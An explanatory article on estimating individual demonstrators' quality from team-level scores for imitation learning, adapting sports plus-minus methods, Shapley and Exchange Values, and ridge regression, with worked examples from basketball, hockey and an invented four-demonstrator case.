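# Rating individual demonstrators from team scores, with methods from sports plus-minus ratings

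## The problem: many demonstrators, one score per team

Rating demonstrators from team scores means working out how much each member of a group contributed when only the group's result is measured. This problem comes up in imitation learning, a family of methods that train an AI system to copy recorded behaviour. A demonstrator is a person or AI system whose recorded behaviour may serve as training data. A developer with many demonstrators of uneven skill wants to know which are worth copying. Sports analysts have worked on nearly the same problem for players for decades, and their methods carry over with some changes.

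Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, describe imitation learning as acquiring skills by observing and replicating one or more experts. Its simplest form is behaviour cloning. The data are pairs of an observation o (what the demonstrator saw) and an action a (what the demonstrator then did). Training adjusts a policy π, the rule that turns observations into probabilities of actions, to make this sum over all the pairs as small as possible:

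−Σ log π(a | o)

The sum shrinks as the policy gives more probability to the recorded actions. It doesn't depend on whether those actions were good, so a clumsy demonstrator's choices count as much as a skilled one's.

That would do no harm if everyone in the data were an expert. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, point out that most existing methods assume demonstrators are equally good or close to optimal, even though the drivers in electric-vehicle data, for example, vary widely in skill. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) raises the same problem with the large datasets used for robot manipulation, and cites earlier work that found big differences between human operators. Pan and colleagues estimate each demonstrator's skill from their behaviour, but their demonstrators act alone, so it is always clear whose work a recording shows.

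In some group work, the only score available is one team score per trajectory, which is a recording of one episode of the team's work from start to finish. *Select to Perfect* (Franzmeyer, Elkind and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of city traffic, where one can count the incidents in a recording, and online conversations, where one can see whether the thread went awry. Judging every move by each driver or commenter would take far more work. In a football match it may be impossible, while the final score is easy to see. The paper's experiments use cooperative games of the same kind. In Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen, and their score is the number of soups they make between them.

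Teams of AI agents can also share a single score. *COSAC* (2026) studies a pipeline in which a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finalizer work in turn on a programming task, and unit tests score only the final program. According to *Which Agent's Skill Should Change?* (2026), language-model agents increasingly work in teams like this and are judged by a single outcome. Developers already train models on recordings of such teams. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (2026) reports fine-tuning a model on only 17 multi-agent episodes, which gave more performance per training token than single-agent episodes did.

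A common way to pick good data from such recordings is to keep those that ended well, which *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) calls outcome filtering. Cheng, Rokhlenko and colleagues (2026) do this in *DecArena* with teams of agents that pass requests through a network to find the right tools. They score each trajectory from 0 to 1 on a mix of correctness, collaboration and efficiency, keep those that reach 0.5, and turn every valid decision in them into a training example with the whole trajectory's score. So if one agent sends a request in a poor direction and its teammates recover well enough for the trajectory to be kept, its decision enters the training data with the same score as theirs. Franzmeyer and colleagues give the example of a team with two good members and one bad one. If the data is filtered by the team's result,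 the learner will probably copy all three.

### Raw plus-minus and its fault

Ice hockey met this problem early. Goals are rare, and individual counts miss much of what a player does to create or prevent them. Raw plus-minus instead takes the number of goals a player's team scored while that player was on the ice and subtracts the number it conceded in that time. According to *Competing Process Hazard Function Models for Player Ratings in Ice Hockey* (Thomas, Ventura and colleagues, 2013), the Montreal Canadiens are said to have pioneered it in secret in the 1950s, and the coach Emile Francis made it popular in the 1960s. In the 2013 Stanley Cup final, Duncan Keith of Chicago was on the ice for eight Chicago goals and four Boston goals, which gave him a plus-minus of +4.

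A player's raw plus-minus depends partly on his teammates. Gramacy, Taddy and Tian (2015), in *Hockey Player Performance via Regularized Logistic Regression*, illustrate this by imagining themselves on Chicago's roster, always skating alongside Keith. His plus-minus would drop and theirs would be far better than they deserved, though nobody's ability had changed. Raw plus-minus is a marginal effect, meaning that it averages over everything else that changes when the player steps on the ice, including teammates and opponents. The quantity of interest is a partial effect, the player's own influence with the others held fixed. Raw plus-minus is also noisy for players with little ice time. Gramacy, Jensen and Taddy (2012), in *Estimating Player Contribution in Hockey with Regularized Logistic Regression*, observe that a few chance plays can sharply raise or lower such a player's score.

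Basketball shows how large the distortion can get. Deshpande (2025), in *Lecture 4*, computes raw plus-minus for the 2024–25 NBA season. Shai Gilgeous-Alexander, the league's Most Valuable Player, ranks first with +888. His Oklahoma City teammates Luguentz Dort (+561) and Isaiah Joe (+552) rank second and third, and a third teammate, Aaron Wiggins, ranks sixth. Joe mostly came off the bench, which suggests he was not one of the best players in the league. The three teammates probably ranked so high because they shared the court with other strong players.

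### Rosenbaum's regression

Adjusted plus-minus (APM) is the standard fix. Ilardi (2007) reports in *Adjusted Plus-Minus* that at least three people worked it out independently in the early 2000s: Ilardi, Jeff Sagarin and the economist Dan Rosenbaum. Later writers usually start from the version Rosenbaum (2004) published in *Measuring How NBA Players Help Their Teams Win*.

Rosenbaum cuts every game into stretches in which nobody substitutes, so that the same ten players are on the court throughout. Each stretch is one row of data, and a season yields over 60,000 of them. Every player has a column. The entry is +1 if the player is on the court for the home team, −1 if on the court for the away team, and 0 if not playing. The outcome Y is the home team's net points per 100 possessions (a possession being one team's turn with the ball), which puts long and short stretches on one scale. The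 model is then

Y = b₀ + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₖXₖ + e

where the X's are the player columns, b₀ is the home side's general advantage and e is whatever the lineup does not explain, much of it luck. Ordinary least squares picks the b's that make the squared gaps between actual and predicted outcomes, added up over all rows, as small as possible. Each b is a player's rating. The difference between two players' b's is the estimated change in the margin, per 100 possessions, if one replaced the other and the remaining nine stayed put.

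Only the differences between players' b values are meaningful. Every row holds five +1s and five −1s, so adding the same amount to every player's b changes no prediction. Rosenbaum sets the scale by measuring everyone against a pooled group of reference players, then shifts it so that the average player is at zero.

The method can find a good player on a bad team. In Ilardi's ratings for 2006–07, Kevin Garnett was virtually tied for first in the league, while all four of his fellow starters in Minnesota rated below average. The method also removes credit a player gets from strong teammates. In Deshpande's regression on the 2024–25 data, Dort rates only 1.9 points per 100 possessions above a baseline of little-used players, compared with 10.3 for Gilgeous-Alexander.

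But the same regression ranks Tobias Harris first, Mouhamed Gueye second and Devin Carter third, and leaves the Most Valuable Player out of the top ten. That is probably due in part to the choice to weight a stretch of one possession as heavily as a stretch of twenty. Noise is a more general problem, though. Rosenbaum called his own first ratings "quite noisy" and then blended them with individual statistics. The regression removes a bias but increases variance, and much later work has tried to reduce that variance. The approach has still lasted, and *Lineup Regularized Adjusted Plus-Minus (L-RAPM)* (2026) treats metrics built on APM as the gold standard for rating players.

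### From players to demonstrators

Most of the set-up translates directly.

| In Rosenbaum's regression | With demonstrators |
|---|---|
| Player | Demonstrator |
| Stretch without substitutions (one row) | Trajectory (one row) |
| +1 home, −1 away, 0 not playing | 1 in the lineup, 0 otherwise; −1 only if a rival team takes part |
| Net points per 100 possessions | Team score, on a scale that suits long and short tasks alike |
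| Home advantage b₀ | General level of the scores |
| Strength of the opponents | Difficulty of the task |
| Coefficient b | Rating |

The biggest difference from basketball is that the demonstrators have no opponents. When two cooks play Overcooked or four agents write a program, the −1s disappear and the outcome is a team score instead of a margin. In basketball, the opposing players' columns account for how hard a stretch was. Without them, a demonstrator who happened to get easy tasks will look good just because of that, and adding columns for the task or the type of task corrects for this. Even without the −1s, the ratings have no fixed zero point if every team is the same size, because raising every rating by one point and lowering b₀ by the team size leaves the predicted scores unchanged.

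Rows are also likely to be scarcer. A basketball game produces dozens because coaches keep substituting players and the score updates throughout the game. A team of agents often keeps the same members from start to finish and gets its score only at the end, so it produces one row, however much work it does.

Finally, each column must represent an identifiable demonstrator. A basketball player is the same person all season, but for an AI system one has to decide whether a new version, or the same model with a different prompt, is still the same demonstrator. Franzmeyer and colleagues describe a worse case, where a dataset's publishers anonymise it by giving every participant a new identifier in every trajectory. No identifier then appears twice, so team scores alone cannot distinguish anyone's contribution from their teammates'.

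### Four demonstrators, nineteen trajectories

A small invented example without any noise shows the fault and the repair together. Four demonstrators work in pairs, and a pair's score is simply the sum of its members' values: A is worth 16, B and C are worth 10 each, and D is worth 7. Whoever rates them sees only the lineups and the scores. The data hold

- A with B, eight times, scoring 26
- A with C, once, scoring 26
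- C with D, eight times, scoring 17
- B with D, once, scoring 17
- A with D, once, scoring 23

The nearest thing to raw plus-minus is each demonstrator's mean team score.

| Demonstrator | True value | Mean value of partners | Mean team score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 9.7 | 25.7 |
| B | 10 | 15.0 | 25.0 |
| C | 10 | 8.0 | 18.0 |
| D | 7 | 10.6 | 17.6 |

B and C are equally good, but B looks seven points better only because B spent eight out of nine trajectories with A, while C spent eight out of nine with D. B also looks almost as good as A, and C almost as bad as D. Outcome filtering would do no better, since keeping only the trajectories that score 20 or more would leave eight recordings of B in the training set for every one of C.

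Now run the regression, with one row per trajectory and a 1 for each of the two members. Because a pair's score is a plain sum in this example, b₀ can stay out. The ratings have to satisfy

A + B = 26, A + C = 26, C + D = 17, B + D = 17, A + D = 23

The first two equations make B and C equal. Subtracting the fourth from the first gives A − D = 9. Combined with A + D = 23, this gives A = 16 and D = 7, so B = C = 10. These are the only values that fit all nineteen rows exactly, so least squares returns them. With b₀ in the model, the regression would still give the differences (A is six points above B and C, and nine above D), which are enough to choose between demonstrators.

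The same comparisons can be made directly from the scores. Replacing B with C alongside A leaves the score at 26, while replacing B with A alongside D raises it from 17 to 23. That 23 comes from the only trajectory A and D share. If luck had raised it to 25, the regression would have returned 17 for A, 9 each for B and C, and 8 for D. The fit would still have been perfect, so there would have been no sign of a problem. Real scores always contain some luck, and lineups are often about this uneven.

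### The decisions a rater has to take

Making such ratings involves several choices, and it helps to make them in this order because the early ones limit what the later ones can achieve.

1. What should the rating measure? *Agents that Matter* (2026) shows that an AI agent's measured importance depends on what one does to the agent (remove it, say, or swap in another model), on which teams one compares and on the metric.
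2. Can the recorded lineups tell the members apart? Where they barely can, ridge regression, which pulls ratings toward a common centre, will steady the estimates, and someone has to choose how hard it pulls.
3. Is it still possible to decide who works with whom? A few well-chosen pairings, like the one of A with D, can be worth more than many repeats of a familiar one.
4. What should one assume about demonstrators who appear in only a handful of trajectories?
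5. Where does zero lie? It can be the average demonstrator, or whoever could cheaply fill the place.
6. Do contributions add up at all? The example made them do so by construction, but a good reviewer may be worth a lot next to a careless implementer and very little next to a careful one.
7. How will one test the ratings, and how much of the ranking is solid enough to report?
8. What should training do with them? A developer can drop everyone below a cut-off or give the better demonstrators more weight, and a strict cut-off leaves less data to learn from.

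## Deciding what "quality" should mean

In the example of A, B, C and D, quality had an obvious meaning because every pair's score was the sum of two fixed values. Real teams may have no such values, so an analyst has to choose a definition of quality before estimating it. The main candidates are the regression coefficient, the Shapley value and the Exchange Value.

Let N be the pool of n demonstrators, S any group drawn from it, and v(S) the average score that group would get over many attempts.

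### Adding, removing and swapping

The regression coefficient rests on the assumption that

v(S) = b₀ + the sum of bᵢ over all members i of S

Here bᵢ is what demonstrator i adds to any group. If that amount depends on who else is in the group, least squares still returns estimates, but they only describe the best additive approximation to the scores of the lineups in the data, with common lineups counting more than rare ones.

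The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, doesn't need contributions to add up. Imagine the members of the pool joining one at a time in random order, and credit each with the change in score at the moment of joining. Averaged over all orders, this gives

SVᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every group S that leaves i out, |S| is the number of members in S, and the fraction is the chance that exactly those members have joined before i. Franzmeyer and colleagues give an example with a pool of two, where the first member alone scores 2, the second alone scores 4, and both together score 10. The first member adds 2 if it joins before the second and 6 if it joins after, so its Shapley value is the average, 4. The second adds 4 or 8, which averages to 6. Shapley values always sum to the full group's score, which is 10 here.

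Each term in the formula compares a group with the same group plus one member, so the formula needs scores for groups of every size, from nobody to the entire pool. Many kinds of teamwork never produce all of these scores. Overcooked always has two cooks. *A model-based restricted shapley value to measure the players' contribution* (2026) points out that a football side has exactly eleven players, while the squad over a season has twenty or more.

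One could set the worth of every impossible group to zero and compute the value anyway. A member who completes a team of the right size would then get credit for the team's whole score, a member who joins a complete team would get the blame for reducing that score to zero, and joining at any other point would count for nothing. In the four-demonstrator example, where only pairs can work, A would get a value of 1.75, although A contributes 16 to every pair. The values would no longer measure how much each member adds, but they would still rank the members correctly. *Rankings and values for team games* (Hernández-Lamoneda and Sánchez-Sánchez, 2010) studies games in which only groups of one size can have a non-zero value, and shows that there is essentially one way to rank the players.

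Teams of AI agents can sometimes run without one member, which would supply some of the missing scores. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, caution against this. Deleting an agent's message changes what every later agent that would have read it receives. An implementer, for example, might get no plan. The comparison then measures the value of having the agent present, not the quality of its message, and running more trials does not correct this. Chen and colleagues instead replace the message with a different one and let the rest of the team finish.

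The Exchange Value also works by swapping. Put the other n − 1 demonstrators in a random order, take the first m of them as a team, replace the last of these with i, and note the change in score. The Exchange Value is the average change over all orders and all team sizes m from 1 to n − 1. Both teams in each comparison are the same size, so one can simply leave out the sizes that never occur. With a single team size m, it comes to

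EVᵢ = (mean score of all m-member teams with i) − (mean score of all m-member teams without i)

Swapping one member for another only makes sense if they can take each other's places, and Franzmeyer and colleagues assume a game in which it makes no difference who fills which position. That assumption is doubtful for a planner and a reviewer, so it would be safer to swap planners only with other planners.

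### When the rankings agree

Where groups of every size have a score, Franzmeyer and colleagues prove that

EVᵢ = n/(n − 1) × (SVᵢ − v(N)/n)

The term v(N)/n is an equal share of the full group's score. The Exchange Value subtracts this share from each demonstrator's Shapley value and multiplies the result by the same factor for everyone, so the two values rank the demonstrators identically. In the pool of two, the equal share is 5 and the factor is 2, so Shapley values of 4 and 6 become Exchange Values of −2 and +2.

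Exchange Values have a different zero point from Shapley values. They sum to zero, so a positive one means that putting this demonstrator in someone else's place raises the score on average. Whether the average is the right zero is a separate choice. A demonstrator who never affects any group's score has a Shapley value of 0 but an Exchange Value of −v(N)/(n − 1), because they take up a place someone else could have used.

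Now suppose that contributions do add up, so that v(S) is the sum of the members' own values. Replacing j with i changes the score by vᵢ − vⱼ, whoever else is on the team. Averaging over every possible j gives

EVᵢ = vᵢ − (mean value of the other n − 1 demonstrators)

For A this is 16 − 9 = 7, where 9 is the mean of 10, 10 and 7. B and C each get −1, and D gets −5. The right-hand side also equals n/(n − 1) times the gap between vᵢ and the mean of the whole pool. The regression's ratings are these gaps without the factor, so they give the same ranking. The factor here is 4/3, so A is six points above B by the regression and eight points above by the Exchange Value.

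The connection with regression extends beyond the additive case. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) sets out the known result that the Shapley value is the coefficient of an additive regression fitted to every possible group. The regression gives the least weight to groups of middling size and must fit the empty group and the full pool exactly. Similarly, for teams of one fixed size, if every possible lineup appears equally often, the ordinary least-squares ratings equal (n − 1)/n times the Exchange Values, apart from a constant shift, even when contributions don't add up. So, luck aside, if the lineups vary enough to separate the members' ratings, the regression ratings and the Exchange Values differ beyond this scaling and shift only when contributions don't add up and the lineups are unbalanced.

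### When the lineups are not random

The Exchange Value is an average over all possible teams, but a dataset contains only some of them. Franzmeyer and colleagues state that if the observed groups are a uniformly random sample of the permitted ones, the estimate is unbiased and converges to the true value as the sample grows. They met this condition in their StarCraft experiments by drawing 100 teams at random from a pool of 200 agents. Existing recordings seldom meet it. In football, as the restricted-Shapley paper notes, the observed line-ups are not random and tactics rule out many combinations.

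The nineteen trajectories in the example badly violate the condition. Subtracting the mean score of the trajectories without a demonstrator from the mean of those with that demonstrator gives the wrong ratings for B and C, which should both be −1. B's nine trajectories average 25 and the other ten average 18.5, so B gets +6.5. C's trajectories average 18 and the others average 24.8, so C gets −6.8.

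| Demonstrator | Exchange Value | With minus without, counting every trajectory | With minus without, counting each observed pair once |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 8.7 | 8 |
| B | −1 | 6.5 | −0.5 |
| C | −1 | −6.8 | −0.5 |
| D | −5 | −8.4 | −7 |

Counting each pair once puts B and C level again, because the eight meetings of A with B no longer dominate B's average. The remaining error arises because B and C are the only pair that never worked together. That gap is small with four demonstrators, but a pool of 200 has about 2.5 billion possible teams of five, and any dataset will lack almost all of them. Estimates for demonstrators with few trajectories are also noisy, even under random sampling. Franzmeyer and colleagues reduce this noise by pooling demonstrators who seem to contribute in similar ways.

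The regression recovered the right answer from the same nineteen trajectories because it assumed that B and C would score 20 together, which is true in the example. If they instead got in each other's way and scored 8, the data would be the same, because no trajectory records that lineup, and the regression would still rank D last. But the true Exchange Values would be 11 for A, −1 for D and −5 each for B and C, which puts D second. No estimator can distinguish the two cases using those trajectories alone, so the choice is between making an assumption about the missing lineups and collecting new data on them.

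### Past contribution and portable ability

All of these quantities depend on what the team score measures, and some choices produce a rating of something other than skill. Deshpande and Jensen (2016), in *Estimating an NBA player's impact on his team's chances of winning*, replace the points margin with the change in the home team's probability of winning. Losing a five-point lead in the last minute of the first half cuts that probability from 72% to 56%. If a 30-point lead shrinks to 25 in the last minute of the game, the probability stays at 100%. Points-based ratings treat both as five points lost. Deshpande and Jensen regress the change in win probability during each of 35,799 stretches of the 2013–14 season on the players on the court, much as Rosenbaum did with points. They also add a term for each team, so a player's rating is relative to his own team's average.

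They describe the result as a retrospective measure, which they consider a fairer account of what actually happened. It does not try to capture a player's underlying ability, and they call it unsuitable for forecasting because a player's situations can change from season to season or even week to week. DeAndre Liggins's season shows why one might want such an account. He played only 84 seconds, coming on when his team already had a 96.7% chance of winning. He made his only shot, took a rebound, and finished with a Player Efficiency Rating (a popular index built from individual statistics) of 129, when the league average is 15.

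For demonstrators, win probability can be a poor measure of quality. Suppose an agent writes a careful fix for a program that was going to fail its tests anyway because of a teammate's error. The fix gets no credit on a win-probability scale, yet it is just the kind of work a developer would want to copy. A team score that gives partial credit captures such work better than one that records only success or failure.

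Changing a rating's scale does not show whether the rating will hold with different teammates. In *From Metrics to Decisions in NBA Analytics*, Zhou and Guan (2026) distinguish four things a rating might measure: retrospective contribution, near-term performance in the same setting, portable skill, and contribution after a specified change of team. A regression on past lineups most directly measures the first. Pulling the ratings toward an average reduces sampling noise, but Zhou and Guan point out that it cannot show that a contribution will persist with different teammates or in a different role. They suggest fitting the model only on what was known before a player changed teams and comparing its predictions with what he did afterwards.

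Franzmeyer and colleagues likewise assume that each agent behaves similarly across trajectories, and say future work should address this. The assumption is easier to defend for an AI system with fixed weights and a fixed prompt than for a player, who ages and gets injured. But even an unchanging system's rating can depend on one partner, as when a reviewer has only worked with a careless implementer.

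### Which quantity for which purpose

The Exchange Value or the regression coefficient is the natural choice for selecting training data. The developer is choosing between demonstrators, so only the comparison matters. The learner will probably work in teams other than the recorded ones, so an average over many possible teammates is more relevant than credit for particular past results.

Neither number measures how much a demonstrator's recordings are worth as training data. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, measured that directly with people who each operated a simulated robot arm alone. On a task of placing a nut on a rod within 25 seconds, a training set from the two least experienced operators had to be 1.55 times as large as one from the two most experienced to give the same success rate. With 100 seconds allowed, the ratio fell to 1.11. Policies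 trained on the less experienced operators' data were slower, and most of the gap between the two groups came from attempts that succeeded only after 25 seconds. A half-and-half mixture needed 13% more demonstrations than the two groups' separate values predicted. With 100 demonstrations and the longer limit, policies trained on the mixture succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 52% for those trained only on the less experienced operators' data.

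Data Shapley applies the Shapley value to the training data itself, treating each training example as a player and the trained model's accuracy as the team score, but it does not fully solve this. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that picking the highest-valued examples can do no better than picking at random because two near-duplicates can both have high values, though the second adds little once the first is included. The method works well when the data contain many bad examples, and *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) found it much weaker on clean datasets than on noisy versions of the same datasets. Individual ratings are therefore likely to be more useful for keeping out poor demonstrators than for choosing among good ones.

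Paying people is a different problem, because the payments have to add up to the amount available. Exchange Values sum to zero, so they can't be used to divide that amount, but Shapley values can. Rearranging the relation above gives each member's Shapley value as an equal share of the total plus (n − 1)/n of their Exchange Value. Shapley values also handle overlap better than asking what the team would lose without each member. If two reviewers catch the same bugs, removing either one loses the team nothing, so neither would be paid under that test. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a case of this with AI agents, in which one role's credit fell from 3 under a sampled reference to 0 under removal, and another's from 11 to 8.

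A retrospective measure like Deshpande and Jensen's also suits paying people for past results. They compare their ratings with salaries and find that Patty Mills ranked third on the San Antonio Spurs but had only the eleventh-highest salary. However, their ratings are too uncertain to set anyone's wages. The 95% interval for LeBron James's rank in the league runs from 3rd to 317th. Franzmeyer and colleagues warn more generally that Shapley and Exchange Values could be misused in any system that judges the individuals concerned.

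Choosing between candidates i and j for the last place on a new team requires the most specific quantity, the difference between v(S ∪ {i}) and v(S ∪ {j}), where S is the set of teammates already chosen. If contributions are additive, any of the ratings can be used to make the choice. Otherwise, the candidate with the higher Exchange Value can be the wrong choice, even if the values are estimated perfectly. In the earlier example where B and C clash, D has a higher Exchange Value than B or C, but a team of A and D scores 23, while A scores 26 with either B or C.

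## Separating teammates who usually work together: collinearity and ridge regression

The regression recovered the right values for A, B, C and D only because A and D had worked together once. Without that trajectory, eighteen remain: eight of A with B, eight of C with D, one of A with C and one of B with D. Everyone has still had two different partners, and the ratings have to satisfy

A + B = 26, A + C = 26, C + D = 17, B + D = 17

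The true values of 16, 10, 10 and 7 fit these equations, but so do 19, 7, 7 and 10, which put D above B and C, and 13, 13, 13 and 4, which make A, B and C equal. Adding any number t to A and D and subtracting it from B and C leaves every predicted score unchanged, because every recorded pair contains one of A and D and one of B and C. More recordings of the same four pairs would therefore not show which set of values is right.

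Some comparisons are still possible, because B equals C in every solution and A is always nine points above D. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if we could work it out from the exact average score of every recorded lineup. The gap between A and D is identifiable here, but the gap between B and D is not. Putting back the trajectory of A with D makes every gap identifiable, since adding t to both ratings raises that pair's predicted score by 2t, and only t = 0 gives 23. No other trajectory helps determine t, so two points of luck in that one score moved all four ratings by a point.

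This problem is called collinearity. The lineups overlap so much that a rater can hardly tell the members' contributions apart. The collinearity is exact in the eighteen trajectories and severe, but not exact, in the nineteen.

### Checking the lineups

The checks for collinearity need only the record of who worked with whom, so a developer can run them before paying for a single score. Let X be the regression's table of 1s and 0s, with a row for each trajectory and a column for each demonstrator. Least squares works with the product XᵀX, which, as Cauchois (2019), in *Regularized Adjusted Plus Minus*, points out, is just a table of counts. Its diagonal holds the number of trajectories each demonstrator took part in, and the other entries hold the number each pair shared. Leaving out b₀ and any opponents, least squares solves one equation for each demonstrator i:

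total score of i's trajectories = Nᵢbᵢ + Σ Nᵢⱼbⱼ

Here Nᵢ is the number of i's trajectories, Nᵢⱼ is the number i shared with j, and the sum is over all other demonstrators j. For A in the eighteen trajectories, the equation is 234 = 9A + 8B + C. Two demonstrators who always work together have the same total and the same counts, so their equations are identical, and any split of their joint contribution satisfies them.

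The simplest check is the rank of X, which is the number of columns left after dropping, one at a time, each column that is a combination of the others. For the eighteen trajectories, X has four columns but rank 3, so one comparison is missing. If every team is the same size, adding a column for b₀ increases the gap between the number of columns and the rank by one. That increase is harmless because it only reflects the missing zero point. Any further gap means that the lineups leave some comparison between demonstrators undetermined.

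The eigenvalues of XᵀX, unlike its rank, distinguish a comparison that rests on one trajectory from one that rests on a thousand. A direction here is any way of changing all the ratings at once, scaled so that the squares of the changes add up to 1. Its d² is the sum, over all trajectories, of the squared change it makes to the predicted scores. The eigenvectors of XᵀX are a set of directions that least squares can estimate independently of one another, and the eigenvalues are their d² values. In the example, after allowing for b₀, the eigenvalues are as follows.

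| Direction (each rating moves by ½) | d² with all nineteen trajectories | d² without A with D |
|---|---|---|
| A and B up, C and D down | 16 | 16 |
| A and C up, B and D down | 2 | 2 |
| A and D up, B and C down | 0.95 | 0 |

The 16 comes from the eight trajectories of A with B and the eight of C with D, each of which changes by one point. If σ² is the variance of the luck in a single team score, the variance of the least-squares estimate in each direction is σ²/d². The comparison in the last row is therefore possible with all nineteen trajectories, but its variance is 17 times that of the first row. Macdonald (2012), in *Adjusted Plus-Minus for NHL Players using Ridge Regression*, describes the same problem using the condition number, which is large when the eigenvalues are very unequal. Small changes in the scores can then cause large changes in the ratings.

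Variance inflation factors show which demonstrators' ratings collinearity affects. A demonstrator's factor is 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variation in their column that a regression on all the other columns explains. If R² is 0.9, the factor is 10, so the rating's variance is ten times what it would be without the overlap. Macdonald aims for values below 10. If all teams are the same size, the analyst must first drop one demonstrator's column and use that demonstrator as the reference, because otherwise the other columns predict each column exactly and every factor is infinite.

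### Hockey lines and other fixed partnerships

Hockey coaches send players out in lines, small groups who come on and go off together. Macdonald gives the example of the twins Henrik and Daniel Sedin, who were almost always on the ice together for the Vancouver Canucks. If they had never been apart, least squares would have had no unique solution for their ratings. The four seasons of data in Gramacy and colleagues' 2012 paper include 1,467 players. Of the more than one million possible pairs, only about 27,000 were ever on the ice for the same goal.

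When two teammates overlap this much, the errors in their ratings tend to go in opposite directions. The scores determine the sum of the two ratings fairly well, so if luck raises one rating, it lowers the other by about as much. Macdonald found an example in his least-squares ratings for the power play, when a penalty leaves the opposing team short a player. Pavel Datsyuk of Detroit, one of the best forwards in the league, spent 90% of his power-play time with Nicklas Lidstrom. Least squares gave Datsyuk a negative rating and Lidstrom an implausibly high one of about 4 goals per 60 minutes.

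Football lineups vary even less. Kharrat, López Peña and McHale (2017), in *Plus-Minus Player Ratings for Soccer*, note that each team could make only three substitutions a match, and that two centre-backs may play together for nearly every minute of a season. Their appearances are then exactly or almost collinear, and least squares cannot reliably separate their ratings. Demonstrators may well be more like footballers than basketball players in this respect, especially if a developer runs the same team of agents on one task after another.

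Basketball coaches substitute far more often, but some partnerships are still hard to separate. *Possession-Level Player Impact in the Pre-Play-by-Play NBA Era* (Jacobs, 2026) reconstructed lineups from old broadcasts and found that Michael Jordan and Scottie Pippen shared over 90% of their stretches of play in the recorded games of Chicago's 1991–92 season. Chicago clearly did very well with both on the court, but Pippen's individual rating for that season is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from −5.83 to +11.02 points per 100 possessions, so he could have been anything from a serious liability to the best player in the league.

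### Ridge regression

The standard remedy is ridge regression. Sill (2010), in *Improved NBA Adjusted +/- Using Regularization and Out-of-Sample Testing*, applied it to basketball, and analysts call the resulting ratings regularized adjusted plus-minus (RAPM). Instead of minimizing only the squared errors, ridge regression minimizes

Σ (team score − b₀ − sum of the members' b's)² + λ Σ bᵢ²

The first sum runs over trajectories and the second over demonstrators. A larger penalty strength λ pulls the ratings more strongly toward zero, and with λ = 0 the method reduces to least squares. Most analysts leave b₀ out of the penalty.

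To find the minimum, set the derivative with respect to each bᵢ to zero. With scores measured from b₀, this gives

total score of i's trajectories = (Nᵢ + λ)bᵢ + Σ Nᵢⱼbⱼ

Ridge regression differs from least squares only in adding λ to Nᵢ. This has the same effect as adding λ imaginary trajectories for each demonstrator, in which they worked alone and scored exactly b₀. These solo trajectories ensure that no two demonstrators have the same equation and that the solution is unique for any λ above zero. In matrix form, the solution is b = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where y holds the scores measured from b₀ and I is the identity matrix.

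There is also a Bayesian way to read the penalty. Suppose the luck in each score is normally distributed with variance σ², and that, before seeing any scores, the rater assumes true ratings are normally distributed around zero with variance τ². Such an assumption is called a prior. The probability of a set of ratings given the scores is then proportional to

exp(−Σ (errors)²/2σ²) × exp(−Σ bᵢ²/2τ²)

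Taking logarithms and multiplying by −2σ² turns this into the ridge formula with

λ = σ²/τ²

The most probable ratings are therefore the ridge ratings. λ should be larger when scores are noisier or demonstrators are more alike. The prior is usually centred on zero, but a rater who knows something about the demonstrators can choose a different centre.

How far ridge regression pulls an estimate toward zero depends on the direction. Along an eigenvector of XᵀX, the least-squares equation has d² multiplying the unknown, and the ridge equation has d² + λ in its place. So the ridge estimate is the least-squares estimate times

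d²/(d² + λ)

With λ = 2, ridge regression keeps 89% of the least-squares estimate along a direction with d² = 16, and half of it along one with d² = 2. If d² = 0, the ridge estimate along that direction is zero, whatever the true value is.

Bajons and Hornik (2024), in *Regularized Adjusted Plus-Minus Models for Evaluating and Scouting Football (Soccer) Players*, describe this uneven shrinkage and suggest that it affects ordinary players more than strong or weak ones. They expect goals to vary most in the directions of important players. That may hold in football, but ridge regression does not guarantee it. The shrinkage factor depends only on the lineups and λ, so if two players always play together, the difference between them shrinks by the same factor whether one of them is brilliant or poor.

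The ridge ratings for the four demonstrators show the penalty's drawback. The table uses all nineteen trajectories and gives each rating relative to the average of the four.

| λ | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the true values) | 5.25 | −0.75 | −0.75 | −3.75 |
| 2 | 3.37 | 0.63 | −1.12 | −2.88 |
| 20 | 1.24 | 0.76 | −0.83 | −1.17 |

B and C are equally good, but any penalty puts B ahead. At λ = 20, B is closer to A than to C, much as in the ranking by mean team score. The regression separates B from A largely through the lineups that occurred only once, and the penalty discounts those comparisons. As λ grows, the ridge ranking approaches that of raw plus-minus, so too strong a penalty brings back the fault that adjusted plus-minus was meant to correct. The scores in this example have no noise, so the penalty only makes the ratings worse. With noisy scores, it also reduces much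 of the error in the poorly measured directions, and that reduction can easily outweigh the added bias.

Macdonald's hockey ratings show the benefit of the ridge penalty, which raises Datsyuk's power-play rating from below zero to 0.77 goals per 60 minutes and lowers Lidstrom's from about 4 to 1.37. Both new ratings are believable for excellent players.

### Two demonstrators who never work apart

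Believable figures can still be wrong about how two teammates compare. Suppose A is worth 6 points more than an average demonstrator and B is exactly average, as are all their other teammates. A and B appear together in 50 trajectories and never apart. Ignoring luck, each of these scores 6 points above the general level. With λ = 20, the ridge equations are

70A + 50B = 300 and 50A + 70B = 300

The solution is 2.5 for each. The ratings sum to 5, close to the true 6, but their difference is 0. More joint trajectories would push both ratings toward 3 and leave the difference at 0. Under least squares, 6 and 0, 0 and 6, and 100 and −94 would all fit equally well. Ridge regression gives the equal split because it has the smallest sum of squares of all the splits with the same sum. This split comes from the penalty, since the team scores would have been the same if B had been the one worth 6 points.

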